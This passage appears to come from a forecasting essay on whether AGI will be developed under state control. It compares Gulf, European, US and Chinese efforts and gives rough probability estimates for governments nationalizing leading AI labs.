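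The Gulf came closest to the frontier in September 2023, when the Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B. It was then one of the best open models and performed at about the level of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released to the public ten months earlier. The institute's next models were much smaller. In 2025, the university and G42 presented K2 Think, a reasoning model that did well in mathematics for its size, but they had built it on a model from Alibaba. Gulf developers now probably trail the frontier by more than a year, and nothing they have released suggests that they are catching up.

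Both countries have the money to build AGI, and both are building very large data centers. But the best chips are American, and the US government decides how many they get and on what terms. American companies will also use much of the capacity of the planned Abu Dhabi campus. The US government probably wouldn't keep supplying chips to a foreign state lab that was about to reach AGI before OpenAI. Gulf funds have also bought minority stakes in the American labs, which is an easier way to profit from AGI than building it. These stakes don't make any of the labs state-owned.

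Europe's public projects are much smaller. OpenEuroLLM started in 2025 with a budget of about €37 million, less than OpenAI spends on computing in eight hours. The European Union also plans AI "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, but companies and researchers will share them. Europe's strongest developer, Mistral in Paris, is a private company. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that countries like these can realistically control how they run and deploy models, but can't train new ones at the leaders' pace. The cost of staying at the frontier multiplies by two to three and a half each year, so even a budget that seems large when approved soon falls behind.

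If a Gulf state lab built AGI first, the answer would be yes without any takeover. Most of the 1% for other countries comes from the possibility that progress will start to depend less on chips. If state-owned developers account for half of that 1%, they add half a percentage point to the narrow estimate. China adds a quarter of 7%, or 1.75 points. Foreign countries therefore contribute a little over two points under the narrow reading and about four under the broad one.

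### How a state project in one country affects the other

The US and Chinese governments each tend to see the other's controls as preparation for war. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic's engineers at the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington won't let a company's values override its security demands. American analysts often conclude from Beijing's steering of Chinese labs that the labs are effectively nationalized. Officials act on these views even though both are exaggerated.

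An open takeover would be far harder to dismiss. If Beijing merged its best labs under military command, that would be a geopolitical shock, one of the triggers for deeper American involvement. If Washington took over OpenAI, Chinese leaders would probably conclude that AGI was close and that the fourth of their own conditions applied.

Suppose each government has a 5% chance of starting a takeover for its own reasons, and a 30% chance of following if only the other one starts. Each then has a 6.4% chance of a takeover overall. The increase over 5% is small because the other government is unlikely to move first. Once one government has started a takeover, though, the other's chance rises from 5% to well over 30%, so a forecaster should raise the estimate sharply as soon as the first takeover is reported.

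An American takeover would matter more than a Chinese one because it would involve the labs most likely to build AGI first, whereas a nationalized Chinese lab would usually be behind. A Chinese project would matter mainly by provoking an American one, but if the takeover slowed Chinese research, the US government might soon feel less pressure to respond.

Milder measures can have the same effect more slowly. The American chip rule makes Chinese labs more dependent on their own state for computing and money. Rhodium Group describes how arguments for slowing AI down can add to this pressure. If self-improving AI is dangerous enough to justify limits on how fast it is developed in the United States, the United States can accept those limits only if China slows down too, so American hawks demand even tighter chip controls.

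An agreement could weaken this cycle. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has suggested an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, potentially including China. The US and Chinese governments discussed a dialogue on frontier AI at their leaders' summit in May 2026. The Cairo Review expects at most narrow understandings on matters like reporting accidents and keeping dangerous models from terrorists. The Commerce Department issued its November rule days before Trump left to meet Xi Jinping again in Shenzhen, so talks have not yet stopped either side from trying to get ahead.
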